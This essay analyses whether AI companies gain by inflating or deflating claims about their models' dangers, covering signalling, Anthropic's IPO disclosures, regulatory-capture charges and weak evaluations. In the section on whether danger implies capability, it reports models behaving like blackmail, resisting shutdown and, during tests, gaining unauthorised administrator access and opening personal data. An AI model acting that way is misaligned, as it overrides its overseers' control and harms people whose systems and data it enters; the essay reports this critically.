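# Do AI Companies Gain by Overstating or Understating the Dangers of Their Models, and Can Their Claims Be Trusted?

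## What companies state about danger, and what inflating or deflating it means

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models regularly tell the public how dangerous those models are. They mostly mean large dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or acting on its own in ways its developers cannot stop. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose recent models include Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, test for such dangers and publish their findings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also warned investors in October 2026 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public.

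AI companies' statements about the dangers of their models are hard to take at face value because a dangerous model is usually a capable one. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also find the security flaws that the hospital would pay to fix. A company that reports danger is therefore also advertising its model's abilities, and it may gain by exaggerating. But the company also answers to regulators, courts and nervous customers, which gives it reasons to play the danger down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when to believe these statements. Applying it requires carefully defined terms, starting with "danger".

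### Four things called danger

It is easy to confuse four things when discussing a model's danger. The first is what the model can do without any limits on it, meaning how much it would help an attacker or how much harm it could do by itself. The second is how likely misuse or misbehaviour is, which depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and on the model's own tendencies. The third is residual risk, the danger left after the company has added safeguards and limited who gets access. The fourth is stated risk, which is whatever the company says about any of the other three.

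The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Under this definition, a dangerous capability alone is not yet a risk, so a company can truthfully report that its model has highly dangerous capabilities but poses very little risk.

Suppose a company called Larch builds a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and expects 200 criminals a year to try to use it against hospitals. Without AI, 1% of them would succeed, or two a year, and with the unprotected model 10% would succeed, or twenty a year. Larch then adds a filter that stops 99% of the criminals from getting useful help, so those criminals fall back on their old methods. The expected number of successful attacks a year is now 200 × (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 2.18. Releasing the model with the filter therefore adds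 0.18 attacks a year, or about one every five or six years.

Larch can now tell one audience that its model makes a criminal ten times as likely to succeed, and tell another that the release adds fewer than one attack in five years. Both statements are true, but the second depends heavily on the share of criminals the filter stops. If the filter stops 90% instead of 99%, the release adds ten times as many attacks, or 1.8 a year. Hardly anyone outside Larch can tell which percentage is right.

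The calculation subtracts the two attacks that would have happened anyway. Bengio and colleagues call what remains marginal risk, the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful models, similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information a model gives that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than such a model.

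### The forms a statement takes

A company can communicate about danger through its actions as well as its words. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses "signal" for any observable output that carries information about a company or its product, including what the company visibly does or doesn't do. Six forms of signal matter most for statements about danger, and outsiders can check some much more fully than others.

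Companies' most detailed statement about danger is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that an older term, model card, strictly refers to the model alone, though in practice each kind of document covers some of both model and system. The difference matters because filters are part of the system, so a test of the model without them measures its capability but not the risk that remains once they are in place. The California Legislature now requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and they may do so in a system card. Developers may redact parts to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redaction. Outsiders can repeat many of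 the unredacted tests on the released product, but almost no outsiders can repeat them on the model without its safeguards.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards under a company's own safety policy. A threshold designation is the company's announcement that a model has reached that level. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated policies for managing risks from such abilities in 2025. Outsiders can look for the promised safeguards, but they have more trouble judging whether the model reached the threshold, because the company wrote the threshold and decides which tests count.

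"Cannot rule out" findings are weaker evidence of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a finding reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model. A short or easy test can rule out very little, so a reader needs to know how thoroughly the company tested the model.

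Outsiders can see that a company has withheld a model, but not why. The model may be dangerous, expensive to run, or unfinished, and until it is released, independent researchers can test it only if the company invites them.

Some executives' forecasts are easier to test than others. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove that estimate. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that he warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (AI programs that act with little supervision) that could take over the entire internet. That forecast can be checked by September 2027, although people could still argue about whether it came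 true because he said only that AI "could be capable" of this.

The last form is the investor document. American companies must disclose risks when they go public, so a warning in a prospectus partly reflects a legal duty. Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX, a rival with its own AI business, gave them 38 of more than 250, by Boston 25 News' count. But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, so length is poor evidence of how worried a company is. Outsiders can't yet investigate statements about what future models might do, but they can investigate statements about past events. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes one such event, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that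 Anthropic said it detected in September 2025.

### Who is listening

Most of these statements reach several audiences at once, and Rosenstock points out that the same signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. The effect on the company depends on how each audience responds, and almost any of them could respond to news of greater danger in a way that helps or hurts the company.

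| Audience | What it may do that helps the company | What it may do that hurts the company |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Pay more for a share in a powerful technology | Pay less, for fear of lawsuits, accidents and new rules |
| Customers | Buy the model because it seems stronger | Wait, or buy a tamer one |
| Recruits and staff | Join, to work on advanced systems or to make them safer | Stay away, or quit |
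| Rivals | Adopt the same safeguards, or slow down | Race to match the model |
| Regulators | Consult the company, or bind its competitors too | Delay the release or add costs |
| The public | Credit the company with candour | Protest, and press politicians to act |

In real events, these responses rarely occur separately. Anthropic published its pages of warnings and later sold its shares at $83 each, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, as WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* reports. The price does not show that the warnings helped, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. On the day trading began, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

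### Inflation, deflation and three hard cases

A company inflates danger when it states more than its own evidence supports, and deflates danger when it states less. Its statements are judged by what it knew when it made them, regardless of what later turned out to be true. Outsiders rarely see that evidence, so they can suspect inflation far more often than they can prove it. Judging by outcomes would be easier, but it would wrongly count every well-founded warning of a disaster that never came as inflation.

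Readers disagreed widely about the risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company trying to go public. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accused the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, which doesn't test whether Anthropic inflated the danger. Mowshowitz's charge is closer to one of deflation, but to prove it he would have to show that Anthropic's own evidence supports a graver statement. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% does not settle the matter, because the statement that AI could pose an existential risk is true whether the probability is 20% or 0.1%.

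Under this definition, a company can give a sincere warning that proves wrong without inflating the danger. Suppose Larch's model breaks into nine of ten practice networks, Larch warns the public, and its engineers later discover that the practice networks were far easier than real ones. Larch made an honest mistake, because its statement matched its evidence. A company that misreads a result in good faith has also made an honest mistake. But an executive who sincerely believes in a danger that the company's tests give no reason to believe in still inflates it by presenting it as a finding.

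California law draws roughly the same line. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers both overstatement and understatement. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill.

Precautionary designations are harder to judge. Suppose Larch thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Extra safeguards would cost $1 million and prevent all the harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them would do $100 million of damage. Going without safeguards carries an expected loss of $20 million, so Larch should treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, even while believing that it probably hasn't. If Larch explains that it is taking a precaution, it is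 being honest, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If it announces that the model has crossed the threshold, it inflates the danger by presenting a 20% chance as a certainty.

According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

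A company can pick a true statement for its effect without inflating or deflating the danger. Larch might tell investors about the tenfold increase in criminals' success because investors like power, and tell regulators about the 0.18 attacks because regulators like filters. Motive is not part of the definition, and companies often have selfish reasons to tell the truth. But a company does inflate or deflate when its selection changes how much danger it is in effect stating. If Larch tells the public to expect eighteen extra attacks a year and leaves out the filter, it presents capability as residual risk, which is inflation. If it gives a regulator the figure of 0.18 and leaves out that it never tested the filter, it has deflated the danger. A reader's confusion does not by itself prove either charge because, as Rosenstock warns, a signal can mislead people when its sender had no such intention.

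### Types, equilibrium and three questions

The definitions so far apply to single statements. Game theory can also be used to ask whether a company would keep inflating or deflating the danger once everyone had adjusted to the habit. In game theory, the company's type is what it knows and its audience does not, which here means how capable and dangerous the model really is. An equilibrium is a pattern of statements and interpretations in which no party could do better by changing only its own behavior.

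Rosenstock explains the idea with a coin toss. A sender sees whether the coin lands heads or tails and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who has to work out which side came up. If both want the receiver to get it right, they will in time settle on a code, and then neither gains by departing from it. Either message can come to mean heads, because its meaning comes from how the two use it.

Companies and investors have partly different goals. In a simple example, half the companies are strong and half are weak. Investors would pay 10 for a strong company and 4 for a weak one if they could tell them apart. Each company can call its model "dangerous" or "ordinary" at no cost. In a separating equilibrium, the two types say different things, so investors learn which is which. That can't last here, because if investors took "dangerous" as a sign of strength, a weak company would say it too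 and collect 10 instead of 4. In a pooling equilibrium, both types say the same thing. Here, every company says "dangerous", so investors learn nothing and pay the average of 7. This can last as long as investors take "ordinary" as a sign of weakness, because a company that used the word would get only 4.

If inspectors catch every weak company that calls its model dangerous and fine it 8, the false claim brings in at most 10 − 8 = 2. A weak company gets 4 by telling the truth, so the separating equilibrium becomes stable.

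Three questions about such statements therefore need separate answers, and the pooling case without the fine gives a different kind of answer to each:

- Does the incentive to shade the truth last? It does, because a weak company loses 3 as soon as it stops exaggerating.
- Does the exaggeration deceive anyone? It does not. Investors pay 7, which is what a company that says "dangerous" is worth on average, although they overpay for the weak ones and underpay for the strong.
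- How much information about real capability survives? None, since investors know exactly as much after the statement as they did before it.

Exaggeration would deceive a more trusting audience. Investors who took every company at its word would pay 10 for weak ones. Statements can also convey partial information. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 result about cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make, bind no one and can't be checked. As the aims of the speaker and the listener move apart, the speaker's words carry less information, and eventually none.

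## The argument that danger claims are advertising

Many critics of the AI industry believe that companies talk about danger because danger sells. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, put the idea in one line: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A company that calls its model dangerous implies that the model is capable.
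2. Buyers and investors pay more for a capable model.
3. The company gains more this way than it loses through regulation and public fear.
4. Companies therefore make these claims for gain, and the public should discount them.

### Where the argument came from

Part of the argument's vocabulary comes from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech and introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. Vice, which devoted a podcast episode to the idea, described criti-hype as a kind of technology doomerism from people with something to sell. But Vinsel's main targets were critics and academics, not companies. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 follow-up in which he complained that researchers chase the latest hyped technology and neglect things that already hurt people. Others have since changed the word's meaning. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an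 essay for a campaign group, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". The critics Vinsel wrote about had no AI model to sell, so his essay can't explain why a company would warn about its own.

The charge that AI companies use danger claims as advertising spread in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let only a few vetted firms use it to find security flaws. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" the same month. But OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival and has restricted access to its own cyber tools, and Altman himself warned of existential risk in 2023. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,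 Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender's comment in BBC Future's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

A second wave followed in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Marx argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the education company Coursera, listed publicity, investors' money, and rules that hold back competitors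 as motives for such warnings.

Some critics think the companies want to distract people more than to impress them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies, he argued, respond by talking about possible future harms. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) accuses the companies of trying both to distract and to impress. Evidence about sales can't refute the distraction argument, because a company could gain from distraction even if customers paid no more for a dangerous model.

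### Does danger imply capability?

An AI model can be dangerous because it is powerful or because it is faulty. Cars can be dangerous for the same two reasons, but buyers will pay extra for a very powerful engine and not for failing brakes.

Anthropic's prospectus covers both kinds of danger. The company warned that criminals could use its models to write malware and attack infrastructure, which also implies that the models are good at such work. But it also disclosed that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information.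 Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A customer may admire the skill involved but is unlikely to want a model that does this on their own network.

Nolan describes another warning that would make a poor advertisement. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic told investors that misbehaviour by its models could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems. Any business that uses Claude to write software has reason to worry about the same risk.

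Forecasts imply even less about the product on sale. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate covers every company's future models, so it gives buyers no reason to choose Claude over a rival today. Even a model dangerous enough to break into networks may be bad at office work such as answering emails.

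The first step of the argument therefore works best for reports that a model has done something difficult, such as finding unknown flaws in an operating system, and poorly for faults and forecasts. Olson suggests that admitting a fault could still help a company. She cites research going back to the 1940s that found people, especially educated or sceptical ones, are easier to persuade when a speaker concedes weaknesses. A company that admits to blackmail-like behaviour by its model might gain a reputation for honesty, though the benefit would come from its candour and not from seeming powerful.

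### Do buyers and investors pay for it?

Companies with networks to defend have an obvious reason to pay for a model that finds flaws before criminals do. There is less evidence that danger claims attract investors. Ng said that talk of wiping out humanity is an effective way to persuade investors that a technology is powerful, but nobody has measured how much it adds to a company's value. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), but neither the offer price nor the rise shows that the warnings helped.

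The Business Times offers a different explanation for the investors' calm. If the fears are overblown, shareholders will profit, and if the fears are right, nothing they own will matter. Suppose a share in Larch, the imaginary company from the previous section, will be worth $100 if AI goes well and nothing if AI destroys humanity, which has a 10% chance of happening. That risk gives investors no reason to pay less for the share, because the cash and government bonds they could hold instead would also be worthless after human extinction. But a 10% chance of an accident that bankrupts Larch and leaves everyone else's savings intact would take $10 off the expected value of the share.

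A company that wanted to impress investors would therefore do better to talk about extinction than about accidents that people would survive and sue over. Anthropic's prospectus covers such accidents too, and Nolan reports its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. But Anthropic gave that warning partly out of legal duty, so it shows little about what the company would choose to advertise.

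The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claimed in June that the companies' bankers wanted them to tone down the fear before their share sales. If that is right, the bankers thought that frightening investors would lower the share price.

### Does the gain exceed the cost?

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz disputed this step of the argument in his newsletter, Big Technology. He pointed out that AI is already unpopular in the United States and that politicians responded to the Anthropic researchers' warnings by calling for hearings and pauses in building data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares, so a pause was among the worst things that could happen to them. He concluded, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure."

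According to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico report, Anthropic itself told investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment when it bids for government contracts. Anthropic's largest political fight is weaker evidence that danger claims hurt a company. Nolan reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump's order was a response to restrictions on customers, which a company can impose without calling its model dangerous.

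Kantrowitz shows that warnings harm the companies that issue them, but not that the harm outweighs the gains. He also expected that the warnings could weaken both companies' share sales. Anthropic's sale succeeded, but this neither confirms nor refutes his prediction.

A company can gain from a warning that hurts the industry as a whole, because its rivals share the harm. Fortune (2026) reports a critic's complaint that Amodei has fuelled the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres around the country. That opposition affects every AI company, while the reputation for having a powerful model may belong to one. Suppose a hypothetical company, Larch, shares the market equally with four rivals. Its warning earns it $60 million in extra sales and costs the industry $100 million in delayed data centres, or $20 million per company. Larch comes out $40 million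 ahead, and its four rivals together lose $80 million. But if politicians punish only Larch, it bears the whole $100 million cost and loses $40 million overall.

Anthropic's situation is probably somewhere in between, because opposition to data centres affects all AI companies, but the White House has singled Anthropic out for criticism. Without figures for either the gain or the harm, this step of the argument remains unproven.

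### The regulatory-capture charge

Some critics accuse the companies of seeking a different benefit, rules that burden smaller rivals. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this charge against Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in October 2023. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports his fear that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI.

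David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, made the best-known version of this argument on 14 October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

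LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic published its account of the Chinese hacking campaign and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The Stack reports that LeCun told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". He was particularly concerned for open models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he believed companies were using questionable studies to push for rules that would put such models at a disadvantage.

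The charge is plausible in theory because many compliance costs are the same for large and small companies. Suppose a new law costs every developer $10 million a year. Larch, with revenue of $10 billion, spends 0.1% of it on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 20% and may have to close. If Larch then earns more than $10 million in profit from the start-up's former customers, it gains from the law. Kantrowitz's reply has less force here, because Larch relies on public fear to get the law passed. A pause on all AI development would still hurt Larch, so it needs enough fear to produce a costly rule but not so much that it leads to a pause.

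Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The rules themselves are a more useful guide than these replies, and California's 2025 law places its heaviest duties on large developers, which makes it an odd way to hold back start-ups.

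Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill is a harder case. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a hostile account, says regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Such a limit depends on what a model can do, whoever built it, so it would also bind Anthropic's strongest models. But a company that gives its model away can't filter or monitor how people use it afterwards, so it may struggle to show that the model stays below the limit. LeCun's worry about open models is therefore stronger than Sacks's worry about start-ups.

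Sacks and LeCun believe that AI companies talk about danger to bring about regulation they want, while the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that such talk helps keep regulators away. Both could be right about different rules, but critics who can explain any outcome as the company's plan haven't tested their theory. To test it, critics need to name the rule the company wants and show whom it would hurt.

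Sacks and LeCun also have interests at stake, so if motive is a reason to discount Anthropic's warnings, it is also a reason to discount their criticism. Sacks comes from venture capital, which invests in start-ups, and LeCun worked for a company that released open models and now runs an AI company.

### People who warned without a product to sell

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the fullest case against all these charges in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He starts with people who have no AI company to promote, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio took up the same cause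 that year.

Some warnings come from employees who quit. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. People rarely give up that much money to advertise a former employer. Kantrowitz notes that leaving can bring rewards, including book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings". It is harder to judge the motives of employees who warn but stay, as Hubinger did, because they may be risking their careers while holding shares that would rise if investors were impressed.

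These witnesses are not fully independent of one another. People who form their views in the same conversations provide less evidence than the same number who reach them separately. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which two of the most prominent voices, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and now sits on its board.

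Alexander's strongest evidence is what founders said before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he worried publicly that companies would race one another and neglect safety. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he asked governments to regulate it.

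This history makes it seem unlikely that founders invented the danger to sell their models. But a founder can hold a real fear and later find it useful. Altman also said in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime there will be great companies". An old belief also doesn't show that a new statement is accurate, so Amodei's views in 2013 don't establish whether Anthropic described a model fairly in 2026.

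In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode divides the industry into engineers who have frightened themselves and executives who use fear to sell software and shape the law. The division is too neat for someone like Amodei, who is both a worried researcher and a chief executive, but it is a useful reminder that there can be several motives within one company.

### What a motive does to the weight of a claim

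The last step of the argument has a good point, but it wrongly treats a motive for making a claim as evidence that the claim is false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. Similarly, whether a model can break into a hospital's network depends on the model and the network, not on what its maker stands to gain.

A motive to exaggerate does make an unsupported claim less informative. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that Larch's new model is dangerous. If Larch had nothing to gain, it would announce a danger 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. An announcement should then raise readers' estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Now suppose that danger claims increase sales, so Larch would also announce a danger 60% of the time when the model was harmless. The announcement should then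 raise their estimate only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If Larch would announce a danger every time, readers learn nothing from the announcement and should stay at 50%. In none of these cases should they go below 50%, so a reader who concludes from the warning that the model must be safe has over-corrected.

A company's motive matters less when outsiders can check the evidence. Suppose an independent laboratory runs a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the laboratory flags Larch's model, readers who had put the chance of danger at 60% should move to about 93%, and readers who had ignored the announcement and stayed at 50% should move to 90%. The two groups now nearly agree about the danger, even though they still disagree about whether to trust Larch.

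Companies often leave out the evidence that would allow such a check. The Stack reports complaints that Anthropic's account of the Chinese hacking campaign gave defenders no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help them recognise an attack. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks working at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A co-founder said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. That may well be true, but without the evidence outsiders had to decide how far to trust METR and Anthropic.

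Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they may be warning about progress that nobody else can yet observe. This is a good reason to listen to them, but it also means that their most important warnings come when outsiders are least able to check them.

### How honest companies can still give a biased picture

The industry's statements could be biased even if every founder were sincere. Suppose 100 people want to start AI companies. Fifty expect AI to become enormously powerful and therefore very dangerous, and fifty expect a useful but ordinary technology. Investors looking for huge returns fund 40% of the first group but only 10% of the second. This produces twenty companies led by alarmed founders and five led by calm ones.

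The public now hears that 80% of AI founders think the technology is very dangerous, when only 50% of the original group thought so. No founder has lied, so a fine for false statements would change nothing. No founder has inflated the danger either, as long as each presents it as a belief and not as a test result. This effect can be called sincere selection, because the bias comes from which sincere people get the money to build companies and attract attention.

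Sincere selection explains how Alexander can be right about the founders' honesty while Serazio is right that their fears help sell the product. It also doesn't require anyone to be deluded. The founders in the example may have thought as carefully as everyone else, but investors chose more of those who had reached one conclusion. LeCun, by contrast, dismissed the alarm over Mythos as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*.

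Nobody has shown how strong this effect is. The Business Times suggests that AI's biggest believers and its most fearful investors may be the same people, which fits the theory but doesn't test it. Investors might instead be choosing founders for their technical skill, regardless of whether those founders fear AI. Some selection also runs the other way, because people who find the danger intolerable refuse to build AI or quit, as Coxon and Kokotajlo did. The colleagues who stay are either less worried or more confident that they can manage the danger.

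One way to estimate the bias is to compare founders with researchers whom investors never had a chance to choose. The survey Alexander cites suggests that alarm is common among academics too, so investors can't have created all of it. But academics also chose to work on AI, perhaps because they expected it to become powerful. And the survey measured their opinions about the technology's future, so it can't be used to check what a company reports about a particular model.

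## Why a company may understate danger, and how it shows

A company that announces a dangerous model may impress buyers, but it can also lose a lot of money. A model that reaches a capability threshold needs extra safeguards, and while the company builds them, it earns nothing from the model and rivals may catch up. Regulators may ask for more documents, and a hospital about to sign a contract may decide to wait. If the model later helps someone commit a crime, the victim's lawyers could use the company's warning to argue that it knew the risk.

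Safeguards also cost money to run. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes what one of them required in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). To stop people from tricking its models into helping with weapons, Anthropic had to build filters into its products and keep their running costs low. It also had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions and handle complaints when the filters blocked harmless work.

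Suppose Larch's newest model has reached a threshold. Declaring this would cost $150 million: $100 million from a two-month delay to the release, $20 million for added safeguards and $30 million from lost customers. If Larch said nothing and was found out, it would lose $400 million in lawsuits and lost trust. Silence is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 37.5% (150 ÷ 400). If the declaration also brought in $60 million from buyers who admire powerful models, its net cost would fall to $90 million, and silence would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below 22.5%. The advertising benefit would reduce the incentive to stay quiet but not remove it.

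The same company might also overstate the danger of AI in general and understate the danger of the model it is about to sell. A chief executive's forecast that AI may one day be catastrophic triggers no safeguards, but a finding that a finished model has crossed a danger threshold does. A company might also hide a model's strength to keep rivals from learning how far ahead the company is.

Karnofsky provides the best evidence that this pressure exists inside a company. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow its work. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. He had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because he was defending the removal of the rule that created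 it, but the admission doesn't flatter his employer.

A series of decisions can understate danger even if each one is reasonable. Suppose Larch has to judge ten times whether a model is dangerous, and the evidence is evenly balanced each time. Nobody could fault it for any single verdict of "not dangerous". But an unbiased company would reach that verdict all ten times only about once in a thousand, so outsiders learn more from the whole series than from any one decision. Anthropic has decided at least one close case the other way. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

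### Weak tests and careful wording

A company can understate danger without writing a false sentence, and the easiest way is to test the model badly. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities, for instance by giving it the right tools or several attempts. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 10% of its attempts. If the company gives it one attempt, it will probably fail, and the company can truthfully report that it failed. But a criminal who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), provided the attempts are independent.

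In June 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the test reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published to show that their models were not too dangerous. His title, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), gives his conclusion. He also collected cases in which better elicitation, or a different way of counting attempts, greatly raised a score:

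| Company and test | Company's score | Higher score | Who obtained the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, a set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers |
| Google DeepMind, an AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind, which later counted several attempts |
| Anthropic, AI research tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR |

Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked these cases, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. They show how large the error can be but not how often it occurs. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman believes Meta was right to conclude that its model had no dangerous hacking abilities, although its test couldn't support that conclusion.

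He mainly complained that companies did not explain how they got from their results to their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three biology tests. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 fell short of that level. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of dangerous scientific knowledge without comparing them with human scores. Its model scored low enough on hacking tests to suggest that it was safe, but DeepMind didn't say what score would have led it to conclude otherwise.

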